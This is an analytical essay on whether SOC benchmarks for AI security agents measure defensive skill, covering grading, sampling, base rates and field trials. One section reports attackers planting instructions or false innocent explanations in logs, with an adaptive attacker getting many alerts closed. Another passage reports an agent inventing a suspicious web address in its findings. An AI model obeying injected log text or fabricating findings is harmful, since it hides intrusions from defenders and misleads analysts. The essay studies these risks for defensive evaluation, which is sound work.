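SecRespond's scores also depend on its graders. They are averages over three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro), all of which were also tested on the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues checked whether this distorted the results. Each pair of judges gave identical marks on 72% to 75% of checkpoints, and the rank correlation between their marks was 0.86 to 0.87. The GPT judge was the strictest. No judge gave noticeably higher marks to its own family, so Claude Opus 4.7 would probably still rank first without the marks it gave itself. Publishing the ranking with each judge left out in turn would make this easy to check.

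Agreement between judges can't rule out a bias they share, such as a preference for long, well-organised reports. A comparison with a human is better evidence. A security expert marked ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' marks. The expert's marks had a correlation of 0.96 with the judges' marks and differed from them by an average of 0.15 points. Wang and colleagues also report that 98% of marks were within one point, but this is weaker evidence because on the planning scale of 0 to 2, a judge that always gave 1 would never be more than one point out.

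The judges evidently apply the marking scheme much as this expert does, but another expert might apply it differently. When Begimher and colleagues had pairs of engineers label SIR-Bench, the engineers agreed on 94.2% of the verdicts, but their lists of findings that required investigation overlapped by only 81.3% on average. Having several experts mark the same SecRespond reports would show how much a score depends on who grades it.

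Averaging three judges keeps a strict judge from favouring one contestant, but it doesn't make the percentage an absolute measure, which matters when somebody sets a pass mark. If a SOC required 60% for both detection and planning, only Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass, and counting the refusal as zero would leave only Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 59%, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would also pass, and Claude Opus 4.7 would pass even with the refusal counted as zero. A slightly more lenient judge could have the same effect as lowering the pass mark by one point.

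## Would the score hold on another attack, in another SOC or on another run?

A SOC that sets a pass mark of 60% needs to know how much an agent's score would change if the benchmark had used different attacks, logs or graders. This question belongs to the generalisability aspect of Messick's framework. If the score would change a lot, it is a poor guide to how the agent will handle a new attack.

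### Where the variation comes from

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, measures how much each condition of a test contributes to the scores. In an essay exam, for example, marks vary with the student, the topic and the marker. In a blue-team benchmark they vary with the agent, the scenario, the question, the environment (the organisation and its security tools), the run and the judge. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to AI agents. Its basic formula is:

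reliability = A / (A + error)

Here A is the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between agents, and the error is the variance from everything else. For a blue-team benchmark, a simplified version of the error is:

error = S/s + E/e + J/j + Q/(s × q) + R/(s × q × r)

The capital letters stand for the variance from scenarios, environments, judges, questions and runs. The small letters are the numbers of scenarios (s), environments (e), judges (j), questions per scenario (q) and runs per question (r). Adding questions to the existing scenarios raises q, which shrinks only the last two terms and leaves S/s unchanged.

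Suppose an agent's results have a variance of 200 between scenarios and 1,800 between questions in the same scenario, in squared percentage points. Ignoring the other terms, three designs would give these errors:

| Design | S/s | Q/(s × q) | Typical error in the agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 scenarios with 74 questions each | 25 | 3.0 | 5.3 points |
| 8 scenarios with 740 questions each | 25 | 0.3 | 5.0 points |
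| 80 scenarios with 7 or 8 questions each | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 points |

Spreading the same number of questions over ten times as many scenarios cuts the error by more than half, while writing ten times as many questions for the same scenarios barely reduces it.

Hardy and colleagues found the same limit in real data from nine benchmarks of agents that browse the web, write programs or serve customers. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, because each benchmark covered so few harnesses. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. None of the nine is a security benchmark, so the figures may not carry over, but more tasks can't make up for too few harnesses in a security benchmark either.

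What counts as error also depends on the claim. A scenario that is hard for every agent lowers all their scores but does not change their ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they analysed. This is a problem for the autonomy claim, which depends on the scores themselves.

### 589 questions about eight attacks

ExCyTIn-Bench has 589 test questions, which looks like a large sample. But they concern only eight attacks, and an agent that misunderstands an attack will probably get several questions about it wrong. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. With n questions in equal groups of m, and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, it is:

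n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Assume a modest correlation of 0.1. The average attack has 589/8 = 73.6 questions, so:

589 / (1 + 72.6 × 0.1) ≈ 71

The groups are unequal, ranging from 11 to 100 questions, which lowers the figure to about 63. Adding more questions about the same eight attacks could never raise it above 8/0.1 = 80 independent questions.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but the results that Wu and colleagues published allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4.5 earned an average reward of 0.491 on one attack and 0.825 on another. Its averages on the eight attacks suggest a correlation nearer 0.05, which would make the test equivalent to about 127 independent questions. Eight attacks are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.2. At 0.2, the test would be equivalent to only 38 independent questions.

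If all 589 questions were independent, Opus 4.5's overall reward of 0.606 would have a margin of about ±0.04. With 71 independent questions, the margin is about ±0.11. The runner-up, GPT-5.1, scored 0.582 and beat Opus 4.5 on three of the eight attacks, so we can't say with much confidence which would do better on a ninth.

Wu and colleagues argue that each attack is an independent episode with its own harmless background activity, and that each contains many separate attacker actions. That is a good reason to count eight scenarios instead of one. But the hundreds of actions within them only add detail about those eight attacks, and we can't tell from them how an agent would handle others. All eight attacks also take place in one fictional company, Alpine Ski House, so e, the number of organisations in the formula, is 1.

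Other benchmarks have the same problem to different degrees. SIR-Bench's 794 cases are variations on 129 incident patterns, so they are worth between 129 and 794 independent cases, depending on how closely the variations resemble each other. Tsegai and colleagues compared agent designs on ALERT-BENCH with McNemar's test, which counts the alerts that only one of two designs gets right. The test suits paired results, but it treats each alert as independent, and nearly all the attack alerts come from the same scanning activity. A significant difference is therefore good evidence that one design would do better on more alerts from that scenario, but much weaker evidence that it would do better on other attacks.

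### An interval for SecRespond

SecRespond has ten compromised machines, and Wang and colleagues publish a score for each, so anyone can work out how uncertain the average is. Claude Opus 4.7's nine detection scores, leaving out the machine it refused to investigate, are 77.8, 82.4, 90.8, 78.9, 71.6, 88.4, 77.8, 83.3 and 59.9. Their mean is 79.0 and their standard deviation is 9.2. With nine scores, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.306 standard errors:

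79.0 ± 2.306 × 9.2/√9 = 79.0 ± 7.1

The model's average on other machines of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 86%. That range includes the scores of SecRespond's second- and third-ranked detectors, Claude Opus 4.6 (78.2%) and Qwen3.7 Max (78.0%).

Comparisons between models are more precise than these intervals suggest, because all the models investigated the same machines. A hard machine lowers both models' scores, so the gap between them stays about the same. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.5 on all nine machines they share, by 9.5 points on average. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a margin of ±9.7 points, which would leave the result in doubt. Using the nine differences gives ±5.8, so Opus 4.7 is clearly better at detection. Its average difference from Opus 4.6, calculated the same way, is 1.1 points with a margin of ±6.3, which is too small to show which model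 is better.

These margins cover only the choice of machines, because the judges stayed the same. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of chatbot scores into scenario, generation and judge. On one widely used benchmark, constant differences in strictness between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in the overall result at the usual settings. Adding scenarios doesn't correct for a judge that is strict on all of them. A judge's errors can also depend on the agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a GPT-4o judge wrongly accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts, depending on the agent, and judges accepted the strongest agent's failures most readily. The study doesn't establish why, but the result is a reason to check SecRespond's judges against human experts again when much stronger agents take the test.

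### Attacks that nobody prepared for

New attacks may differ in kind from the tested ones, and no interval accounts for that. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. There, conventional detection rules find suspicious activity and score its risk. The riskiest alerts go straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 decides which of the rest to close.

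Canale wrote 16 types of attack before tuning the rules and ten more afterwards. Over three simulated two-day periods, the whole system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%) and 14 of 81 of the later ones (17%). Canale attributes the gap to the tuned rules, so Gemini 4 is not the main cause. But an agent that waits for alerts can't investigate an attack that raises none, so its score on a triage benchmark covers only some of the attacks a SOC has to deal with.

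The model's own record was also worse on new material. In the three original periods, 25 attacks depended on its verdict and it lost none of them, though a model with a true loss rate of 10% would do the same about 7% of the time. It lost four attacks in three periods generated after Canale had fixed the design.

Training can make the problem worse. Canale further trained a small model that wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types, using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct verdicts. In all six training runs, that share rose, to between 43% and 86%. A vendor that trains an agent on one benchmark's attacks could raise the agent's score there while making it less safe elsewhere.

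*SherAgent* (2026) analysed a random sample of 596 alerts from a working SOC and found that over half were occurring for the first time. An agent has no earlier case to copy when an alert is new, though a new alert isn't always a new kind of attack.

### When real attacks are rare

A benchmark needs many real attacks to measure how many an agent misses. Real attacks are rare in a SOC, so an agent with the same detection and rejection rates would have a smaller share of real attacks among its escalations there. On SIR-Bench, the agent that Begimher and colleagues ran escalated 461 of the 475 real cases (97.1% detection) and 85 of the 319 harmless ones (73.4% rejection of false alarms), so 461 of its 546 escalations, or 84%, were real.

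Now suppose that 1% of a SOC's alerts are real and the agent's two rates stay the same. Of 10,000 alerts, 100 are real, and the agent escalates 97 of them. It also escalates 26.6% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 2,633:

97 / (97 + 2,633) = 3.6%

As *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) recounts, Axelsson showed that intrusion detection has a base-rate problem, because when intrusions are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

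How rare real alerts are depends on the SOC and on what counts as real. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were linked to successful attacks, while at least 27% came from failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers. Kaspersky's *Security Services Global Report 2026* covers a commercial service that monitors many customers' systems. In 2025 its analysts handled about 300,000 alerts, investigated 39,000 further and reported about 21,000 incidents. Between 7% and 13% of the alerts they handled were therefore real, depending on how many alerts belonged to each incident. The table applies SIR-Bench's two rates to each case.

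| Alerts | Share that are real | Share of escalations that would be real | False alarms per real alert caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR-Bench | 60% | 84% | 0.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, counting failed attempts | 27% | 57% | 0.7 |
| Kaspersky, higher estimate | 13% | 35% | 1.8 |
| Kaspersky, lower estimate | 7% | 22% | 3.6 |
| Illustration | 1% | 3.6% | 27 |
| Yang and colleagues, successful attacks only | 0.01% | 0.04% | about 2,700 |

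Begimher and colleagues write that their share of false alarms, 40.2%, approximates production. That may be true of the cases that reach Amazon's responders after other teams and tools have filtered them, but 40.2% is far from either of these published figures. Filtering makes a large difference. *ADR* (2026) describes a deployed system that monitors a company's AI agents for signs of attack and passes suspicious sessions through two automated tiers before a person sees them. Analysts judged 34% of those sessions to be true positives, and another 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity such as authorised security tests.

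The calculation also assumes that the agent would reject the same share of false alarms everywhere. It might well do better in an ordinary SOC, because SIR-Bench's false alarms are meant to look suspicious, while many everyday alerts are obviously harmless. But it would have to do much better, rejecting 99% of false alarms, for half of its escalations to be real when only 1% of alerts are. At a lower rate, analysts reviewing the escalations would spend more time on false alarms. Without analysts, the agent would act on its escalations itself, and 27 needless responses for each real one could disconnect many machines.

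Counting alerts can also be misleading because the number of alerts varies so much between attacks. At the supercomputing centre, one attack through a badly configured database set off about 1,100 alerts, while four of the 11 successful attacks in the period set off no network alerts. An agent could therefore catch the database attack despite missing hundreds of alerts, and could still miss the other four attacks even if it judged every alert correctly.

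### The same case again

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single run may score an agent too high or too low. Begimher and colleagues averaged ten runs over two weeks and report standard deviations of one to three percentage points. The overall scores are therefore fairly stable, but the agent may still be inconsistent on individual cases.

The agent missed 14 attacks in an average run. If it missed the same 14 every time, the share of attacks it caught in all ten runs would be 97.1%. If its misses were random, that share would be only about 75% (0.971¹⁰), though the average detection rate would be the same. The published spread doesn't rule out random misses, because random errors alone would make the detection rate vary by about 0.8 points from run to run and the rejection rate by about 2.5. A SOC would want to know which kind of miss it faces, because it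 can write a rule for an attack that the agent always misses but not for random misses, which could be on any attack.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work outside security, reports two figures that separate these possibilities: pass@3, the share of tasks an agent gets right at least once in three attempts, and pass³, the share it gets right all three times. On one type of decision, the two figures were equal for GPT-6 Astra, so it got each task right either all three times or not at all. On another type, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right all three times.

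Blue-team studies don't seem to report anything equivalent to pass³. Kassianik and colleagues gave models three attempts at each of Splunk's BOTS v1 questions and averaged the results. Canale comes closest, having repeated one triage experiment and got identical verdicts on all 169 alerts. The model's randomness setting was zero, however, and Canale notes that Gemini 4's output still varied at that setting when it reasoned before answering. Begimher and colleagues could presumably calculate pass¹⁰ from the runs they already have.

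### Another organisation, another set of tools

A login from abroad at three in the morning is suspicious at a small accountancy firm but may be routine at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, where much of the network is open to researchers around the world. SOCs also monitor different mixes of systems. In the SOC that *SherAgent* describes, 80% of the alerts that needed investigation came from cloud systems and 12% from office Windows machines, so a test on Windows logs would cover only a small part of its work.

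Security tools differ too, and two vendors may record the same failed login in different tables, under different names and with different details. An agent may know one vendor's format well from its training data but have to work out the other's. ExCyTIn-Bench uses Microsoft's logs, ALERT-BENCH uses Wazuh, BOTS v1 uses Splunk and SIR-Bench uses Amazon's CloudTrail. These benchmarks also differ in their attacks, questions and scoring, so comparing an agent's results across them wouldn't isolate the effect of log format.

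Canale's simulation gives some idea of how much results can depend on the organisation. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, triaged alerts without the tables that link people, devices and services, the share of attacks that survived triage fell from 30% to 21%. Many companies have incomplete tables. One set of detection rules, with no language model, found 62% of attacks while raising at most ten false alarms a day, but found 32% in a company ten times as large. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Canale had only one kind of log and no such tables, the detection methods found the red team's activity just once within their alert limit.

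| Condition | What researchers have varied | What they have yet to try |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 attacks in ExCyTIn-Bench, 10 in SecRespond, 26 campaigns in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, 129 patterns in SIR-Bench; attack types held back from tuning in Canale | Held-back attack types in most of the benchmarks |
| Organisation | Different cloud set-ups in SIR-Bench; company size and missing records in Canale | The same attack in two different companies |
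| Log format and vendor | Detection without a language model on outside logs, in Canale | The same attack in two vendors' logs |
| Run | Ten runs in SIR-Bench, three attempts in the BOTS v1 study | The share of cases an agent gets right every time |
| Judge | Three language models in SecRespond; several security engineers marking a sample of reports in SIR-Bench | Several human experts marking the same SecRespond reports |

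Researchers could fill the gap in log formats fairly easily by running two vendors' products side by side during one simulated attack, then giving the agent each set of logs in separate runs. ALERT-BENCH's second scenario comes from the same family of datasets as its first and doesn't provide this comparison.

### An attacker who adapts

The error formula treats scenarios as random draws, but attackers choose their methods. An agent that stops 97% of the attack methods in a benchmark will miss every attack by someone who finds one of the other 3% and keeps using it. Adding scenarios improves the estimate of the agent's average performance, but attackers look for the methods it handles worst.

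Attackers can also try to manipulate the agent through the logs it reads, because logs contain text that outsiders supply. An attacker could insert an instruction to ignore the alert or a false explanation for suspicious activity. In OpenSec, Barnes plants such text in the evidence and measures how often it misleads agents. Begimher and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

Canale compared fixed text with an adaptive attacker. The fixed instructions made Flash-Lite close only one alert it would otherwise have escalated, and Gemini 4 none. The adaptive attacker was another language model, which saw only the verdict and could try again. It did much better, mostly by using plausible innocent explanations. Of the attacks that Flash-Lite would otherwise have escalated, the attacker got 22% past the model on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4 it got 17% through on the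 first attempt, and three more attempts added nothing. A benchmark that plants the same text for every agent would therefore probably make a weak agent look much safer than it is.

A real attacker seldom sees the verdict and so learns more slowly, although one who still has access after a week can guess that nobody escalated the alert. The surrounding system also offers some protection. When the adaptive attacker targeted Canale's complete system, it twice persuaded Gemini 4 to close an alert, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. All seven attacks it tried to hide stayed in the analysts' queue. That is a small sample, and a system that lost a third of such attacks would still keep all seven about 6% of the time.

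## Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

An agent's benchmark scores could be nearly the same across new attacks, new organisations and repeated runs, and still measure something other than skill at defence. The external aspect of Messick's framework concerns how scores relate to other measures and to job performance.

### Skill or format?

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

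Suppose researchers test many agents on triage and on investigation, using two formats for each skill. Guided questions tell the agent what to look for, while open investigation gives it only an alert or a set of logs. The correlations below are invented. In each cell, the first number is what researchers might see if scores mostly reflect skill, and the second is what they might see if scores mostly reflect format.

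| | Triage, guided | Triage, open | Investigation, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, open | 0.75 / 0.25 | | |
| Investigation, guided | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.20 | |
| Investigation, open | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.25 |

If scores reflect skill, agents that do well at guided triage should also do well at open triage (a correlation of 0.75), which is convergent evidence. Triage and investigation scores should be less closely related, even in the same format (0.35), which is discriminant evidence. If scores reflect format, guided triage scores should correlate more strongly with guided investigation scores (0.80) than with open triage scores (0.25). Guided scores would then be weak evidence of how well an agent would perform in a SOC, where nobody supplies the questions.

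All six correlations might also be close to 0.8. The agents would then differ mainly in one general ability, and the tests would barely distinguish the separate skills they are named after.

### The same models on different benchmarks

Published results fill very few cells of this matrix. SIABench fills one, because Jajodia and colleagues ran four models on both guided investigation and guided triage in the same harness. The triage column combines their two sets of alerts.

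| Model | Investigation questions correct, average per scenario | Triage verdicts correct, of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 127 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 132 (98%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 49.3% | 119 (88%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.5% | 93 (69%) |

The two rankings of the four models have a correlation of 0.8, but a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders give a correlation that high. The formats are also the same, so the table doesn't show how much of the correlation comes from skill and how much from format.

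Comparisons between benchmarks are no more conclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rank in that order on SIABench's investigations and in the results that Wu and colleagues published for ExCyTIn-Bench, although the three ExCyTIn-Bench rewards come from two different experiments. This order is predictable from the models' ages and sizes, so comparing two closely matched models is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ExCyTIn-Bench, but Sonnet has the higher average of detection and planning on SecRespond. The order may differ because the benchmarks measure different skills, since only SecRespond requires repair plans, or because the harnesses suit different models.

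Agents' absolute scores can also differ between benchmarks. On SIABench, GPT-4o-mini wrongly dismissed 8 of 55 attack alerts, or 15%. On ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a newer and stronger model, dismissed at least 40.4% in every design except their own. Both benchmarks test triage, but SIABench agents are given the relevant network traffic, while ALERT-BENCH agents must search for evidence. The attacks differ too, so format may not explain the whole gap. A buyer who saw only the SIABench figure would have badly underestimated how many attacks a triage agent can miss.

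### Defensive skill or general ability?

A model that writes good code and uses tools reliably will probably do well on any of these benchmarks. Model size dominated the general benchmark scores that Kearns analysed, and it also matters on SIABench. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters averaged 7.0%, 16.5% and 23.3% on its investigations.

The failures behind the lowest scores have little to do with security. The smallest Llama model ran out of turns on 62.9% of the questions, often because it kept repeating the same command. Jajodia and colleagues note that its weak tool use matches its results on a public leaderboard for general tool calling. The best models rarely get stuck like this, so differences between them may depend more on security knowledge, but wrong commands are still among the main reasons they fail.

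Researchers could test for a separate defensive skill by allowing for each model's coding score. If T is triage, I is investigation and C is coding, the correlation that remains between triage and investigation is:

(r_TI − r_TC × r_IC) / √((1 − r_TC²) × (1 − r_IC²))

If triage and investigation scores correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with coding scores, the correlation between the two after controlling for coding is (0.80 − 0.7225) / 0.2775 = 0.28. Most of the agreement between the two security tests would come from something they share with coding. Measuring this reliably would take dozens of models that aren't all closely related.

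GPT-4.1's scores on ALERT-BENCH varied widely between agent designs, although its coding ability was the same throughout. This is one piece of evidence that general ability alone doesn't explain the scores. The difference came from how each design handled alerts, though part of it may be due to instructions suited to this benchmark.

Which ability a score reflects can matter even to a buyer who only wants a prediction. If a free coding leaderboard predicts results in a SOC just as well, the blue-team benchmark adds no information. And if general ability explains most of the score, a high score is weak evidence about the parts of the job that depend on local knowledge.

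### What happens when analysts use an agent

Criterion evidence would come from a study comparing many agents' benchmark scores with missed intrusions, containment times and analyst workload in a real SOC. No such study seems to exist. Each available trial or field study follows one product or research system, so it can show whether that system was useful but not whether higher-scoring systems are more useful.

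The Cloud Security Alliance, a security industry body, tested Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation agent, in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). In July and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate the same two simulated alerts with Dropzone or manually, using Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel. The first alert was about access to an Amazon storage bucket, and the second was about failed logins to a Microsoft account. The group with Dropzone finished 45% faster on the first and 61% faster on the second.

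The accuracy figures are less clear. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) reports gains of 22% and 29%, and Dropzone AI describes its users as 22–29% more likely to reach the correct conclusion. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy as 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, which are gains of 11 and 4 percentage points, or 13% and 5% in relative terms. The larger figures may come from a different measure of accuracy, but the smaller ones are safer to rely on.

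Dropzone also had a stake in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance presents the report as joint work with Dropzone, a corporate member that supported the project, but says that its own analysts interpreted the data and that Dropzone did not influence the content. Random assignment still makes the gain in speed fairly convincing.

The trial measured how much Dropzone helped people rather than how well it works alone. A person made the final decision in both groups, and the published summaries don't include how often Dropzone was right by itself. The alerts had already passed triage, and the study covered cases where people are needed "to validate a malicious finding". If both alerts were malicious, as this suggests, the trial can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or close an alert too soon.

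A Microsoft trial comes closer to testing autonomy. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the company's own agent for judging emails that employees report as suspicious. The product closes emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only the rest. In the trial, 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails. Some saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, some got the emails in an order set by the agent without knowing it, and a control group got them in random order with no help.

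Bono estimated the effect of letting the agent close emails by combining the analysts' answers on the emails the agent flagged with the agent's verdicts on the rest. In this estimate, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from giving analysts fewer harmless emails to read. This is good evidence that an agent can reduce analyst work on one narrow task.

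The agent made no errors on the 93 emails in the trial's collection, so Bono created some by swapping its verdicts and explanations. Analysts shown a false verdict that a malicious email was harmless missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group on the same kind of email.

This matters for any SOC that relies on people to catch an agent's errors. Suppose an agent misses 20% of malicious emails. If reviewers then miss 17% of those, 3.4% of malicious emails (0.20 × 0.17) get past both. If reviewers miss 46%, 9.2% get past both. The analysts caught 54% of the planted misses, and without a review nobody would catch any. Bono nevertheless concludes that reviewing emails the agent calls harmless has little benefit, because analysts usually agree with the agent. Whether the review is worth the extra time depends on how much harm a missed email would do.

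In the trial, the agent caught all 11 malicious emails in the collection, but Microsoft measured its recall at close to 80% on large random samples. An agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹), so luck could explain the perfect score.

### A field study in a working SOC

Banstola and colleagues built an agent called the Companion for the university SOC they studied. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on real alerts, covering 108 tickets. It mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on a single machine inside the SOC. The Companion could search and write a report but couldn't change any system or close a ticket.

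Analysts used at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict on only 67% of tickets. Most of the disagreement came from the Companion's caution. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. In 15 of the 26, a device had connected to a tunnelling service that attackers sometimes use. The analysts knew that students at this university often set up such tunnels. None of the Companion's tools contained that fact, and a benchmark set in a fictional company wouldn't test for it.

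The analysts agreed with the Companion in all 38 cases where it called an alert harmless. This doesn't show that it could close such alerts by itself, because the analysts had read its report before deciding, and the phishing trial shows how much a wrong verdict can influence people. Nobody independently checked the closed tickets. Even if all 38 verdicts were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. The analysts also chose which tickets to give it, and may have avoided the strange ones.

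In one case, the Companion made up a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. It looked like any other finding, and the analyst discovered the error only by asking where the address came from.

The study's three heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, and Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved them 30–50% of their time. That estimate relies on the analysts' recollection of how long manual work takes. The slowest user's measured time was longer than the eight minutes they had quoted for a routine ticket.

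There is even less evidence on containment. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes red-team exercises in which an assistant called CyberAlly cut investigation time from three hours to one and could take some actions under supervision. Analysts had to reverse some of its unintended blocks, so the results reflect the combined work of the analysts and the assistant.

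Better evidence may be slow to come because few SOCs use these agents extensively. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached* covers a report by Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI. Drawing on more than 30 vendor briefings and interviews with people running the products, they found that deployments were shallow and limited to a few uses. The article also cites research firm Gartner's estimate that 1–5% of the market had adopted such agents in 2025.

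### Comparing agents with people

To decide whether an agent can replace its analysts' judgement, a SOC needs to know how well the analysts perform. On SIR-Bench, the agent detected a larger share of attacks than the range Begimher and colleagues report for experienced analysts, but they source that range only to "SOC operational data" and give no sample size or method. The analysts worked under time pressure and on different cases, so part of the agent's lead could come from easier attacks.

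The comparison could also be unfair to the agent, because operational records leave out attacks that nobody noticed. The analysts' true detection rate may therefore be below the reported 85–90%. The agent did no better than the analysts on false alarms. The human figures give a rough idea of what a SOC might expect from its staff, but they can't establish that the agent is better.

To compare an agent with human analysts, researchers would give the analysts a sample of the same cases, with the same tools and a realistic time limit. If the true detection rates were 97% and 87.5%, about 120 independent attacks for each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SIR-Bench has 475 attack cases, so the study would mainly need the analysts' time.

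SIABench is designed for the level of a junior analyst, but the main results that Jajodia and colleagues report compare models only with one another. The security specialists who rated its questions didn't answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully solved 8 of the 25 investigations, which is impressive if junior analysts typically solve 4. If they typically solve 20, the model isn't ready for a junior job. The training websites that supplied the investigations may already have records showing how many junior analysts solve.

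The control group in the phishing trial is a better human baseline, because its members judged emails from the same collection as the agent. They caught 79% of the malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. An agent that scored 80% on both measures, as in Microsoft's larger samples, would catch about as many and raise far fewer false alarms. But the analysts in the control group were outsiders working from screenshots and text files, while Microsoft's own staff would know which senders and internal messages are normal.

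### What medicine found when it checked an exam against patient records

Medicine has faced the same problem with MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark made from American medical licensing questions. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether MedQA scores predict how models handle real patients. For each question, they found ten patient notes from a large hospital in which a doctor had recorded the question's correct answer, a drug or diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on the questions and the patient cases.

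In the table, the last column is a calculation from the published figures. It assumes that all of them cover the same questions.

| Model | MedQA questions correct | Patient cases correct | Cases correct when the matching question was right | Cases correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
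| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Every model did worse on patient cases than on the exam, and the rankings barely match. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA but first on patient cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation as modest, but calculated from the figures it is −0.06, practically zero. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from −0.78 to 0.73, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible. GPT-4 often gave no answer on real notes, and excluding it changes the correlation to 0.18.

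Answers to individual questions predicted more than the rankings did. Alaa and colleagues compare the fourth column with the third and find little improvement, but the third column already includes the cases whose questions the model got right. Comparing the fourth column with the last is fairer, and for five of the seven models that gap is at least 17 percentage points. A correct exam answer was therefore some evidence that a model could use the same knowledge on a patient, even though the total score was a poor guide to choosing a model. The models are old, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its findings about medical AI.

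A SOC version would match each benchmark task with past tickets that required the same judgement, then give several agents the logs as they stood when the alert arrived. Matching would be harder than in medicine, where drugs and diagnoses have standard codes. The ATT&CK catalogue could supply codes for attackers' methods, but it doesn't classify the harmless causes of most alerts, such as a student's tunnel or a new backup program.

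Privacy would be less of an obstacle than it seems. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results. The same approach would suit SOCs well. Banstola and colleagues couldn't release even the Companion's prompts, because these would show an attacker what the SOC doesn't monitor.

The greatest difficulty is knowing the right answers. The hospital study treated the doctor's recorded decision as correct, though doctors make mistakes. Mistakes are harder to discover in a SOC, because a misdiagnosed patient may well come back, while a successful intruder tries not to be noticed. Suppose a SOC handled 10,000 alerts last year, escalated 200 and confirmed 40 attacks among them, but another 10 attacks went unnoticed among the 9,800 alerts it closed. Its records would show that it caught every attack, when it caught 40 out of 50.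 If an agent tested on those records escalates five of the other 10, the test counts them as false alarms, even though the agent caught attacks that the analysts missed.

Re-investigating a sample of the closed alerts would help only a little, because a random sample of 500 would contain none of the 10 missed attacks about 59% of the time. The phishing trial avoided this problem because experts could re-examine all 93 emails, and each email contained most of the evidence they needed. For intrusions, a SOC can plant attacks so it knows at least some of the right answers in advance.

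## What evidence would justify letting an agent run a SOC alone?

A SOC can plant its own attacks and count how many an agent misses, but somebody still has to decide how many misses are acceptable. That depends on how the organisation uses the score. Some mistakes that are tolerable when an agent sorts alerts for an analyst would be disastrous if it were disconnecting servers by itself.

Under the consequential aspect of Messick's framework, harm from acting on a score counts against the test's validity only if it comes from something the test left out or wrongly rewarded. Messick's examples mostly concern people who get undeservedly low scores. With blue-team benchmarks, the bigger danger is an undeserved high score. For example, a SOC might let an agent isolate servers because it did well on a triage test that didn't cover containment.

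### How people use the scores

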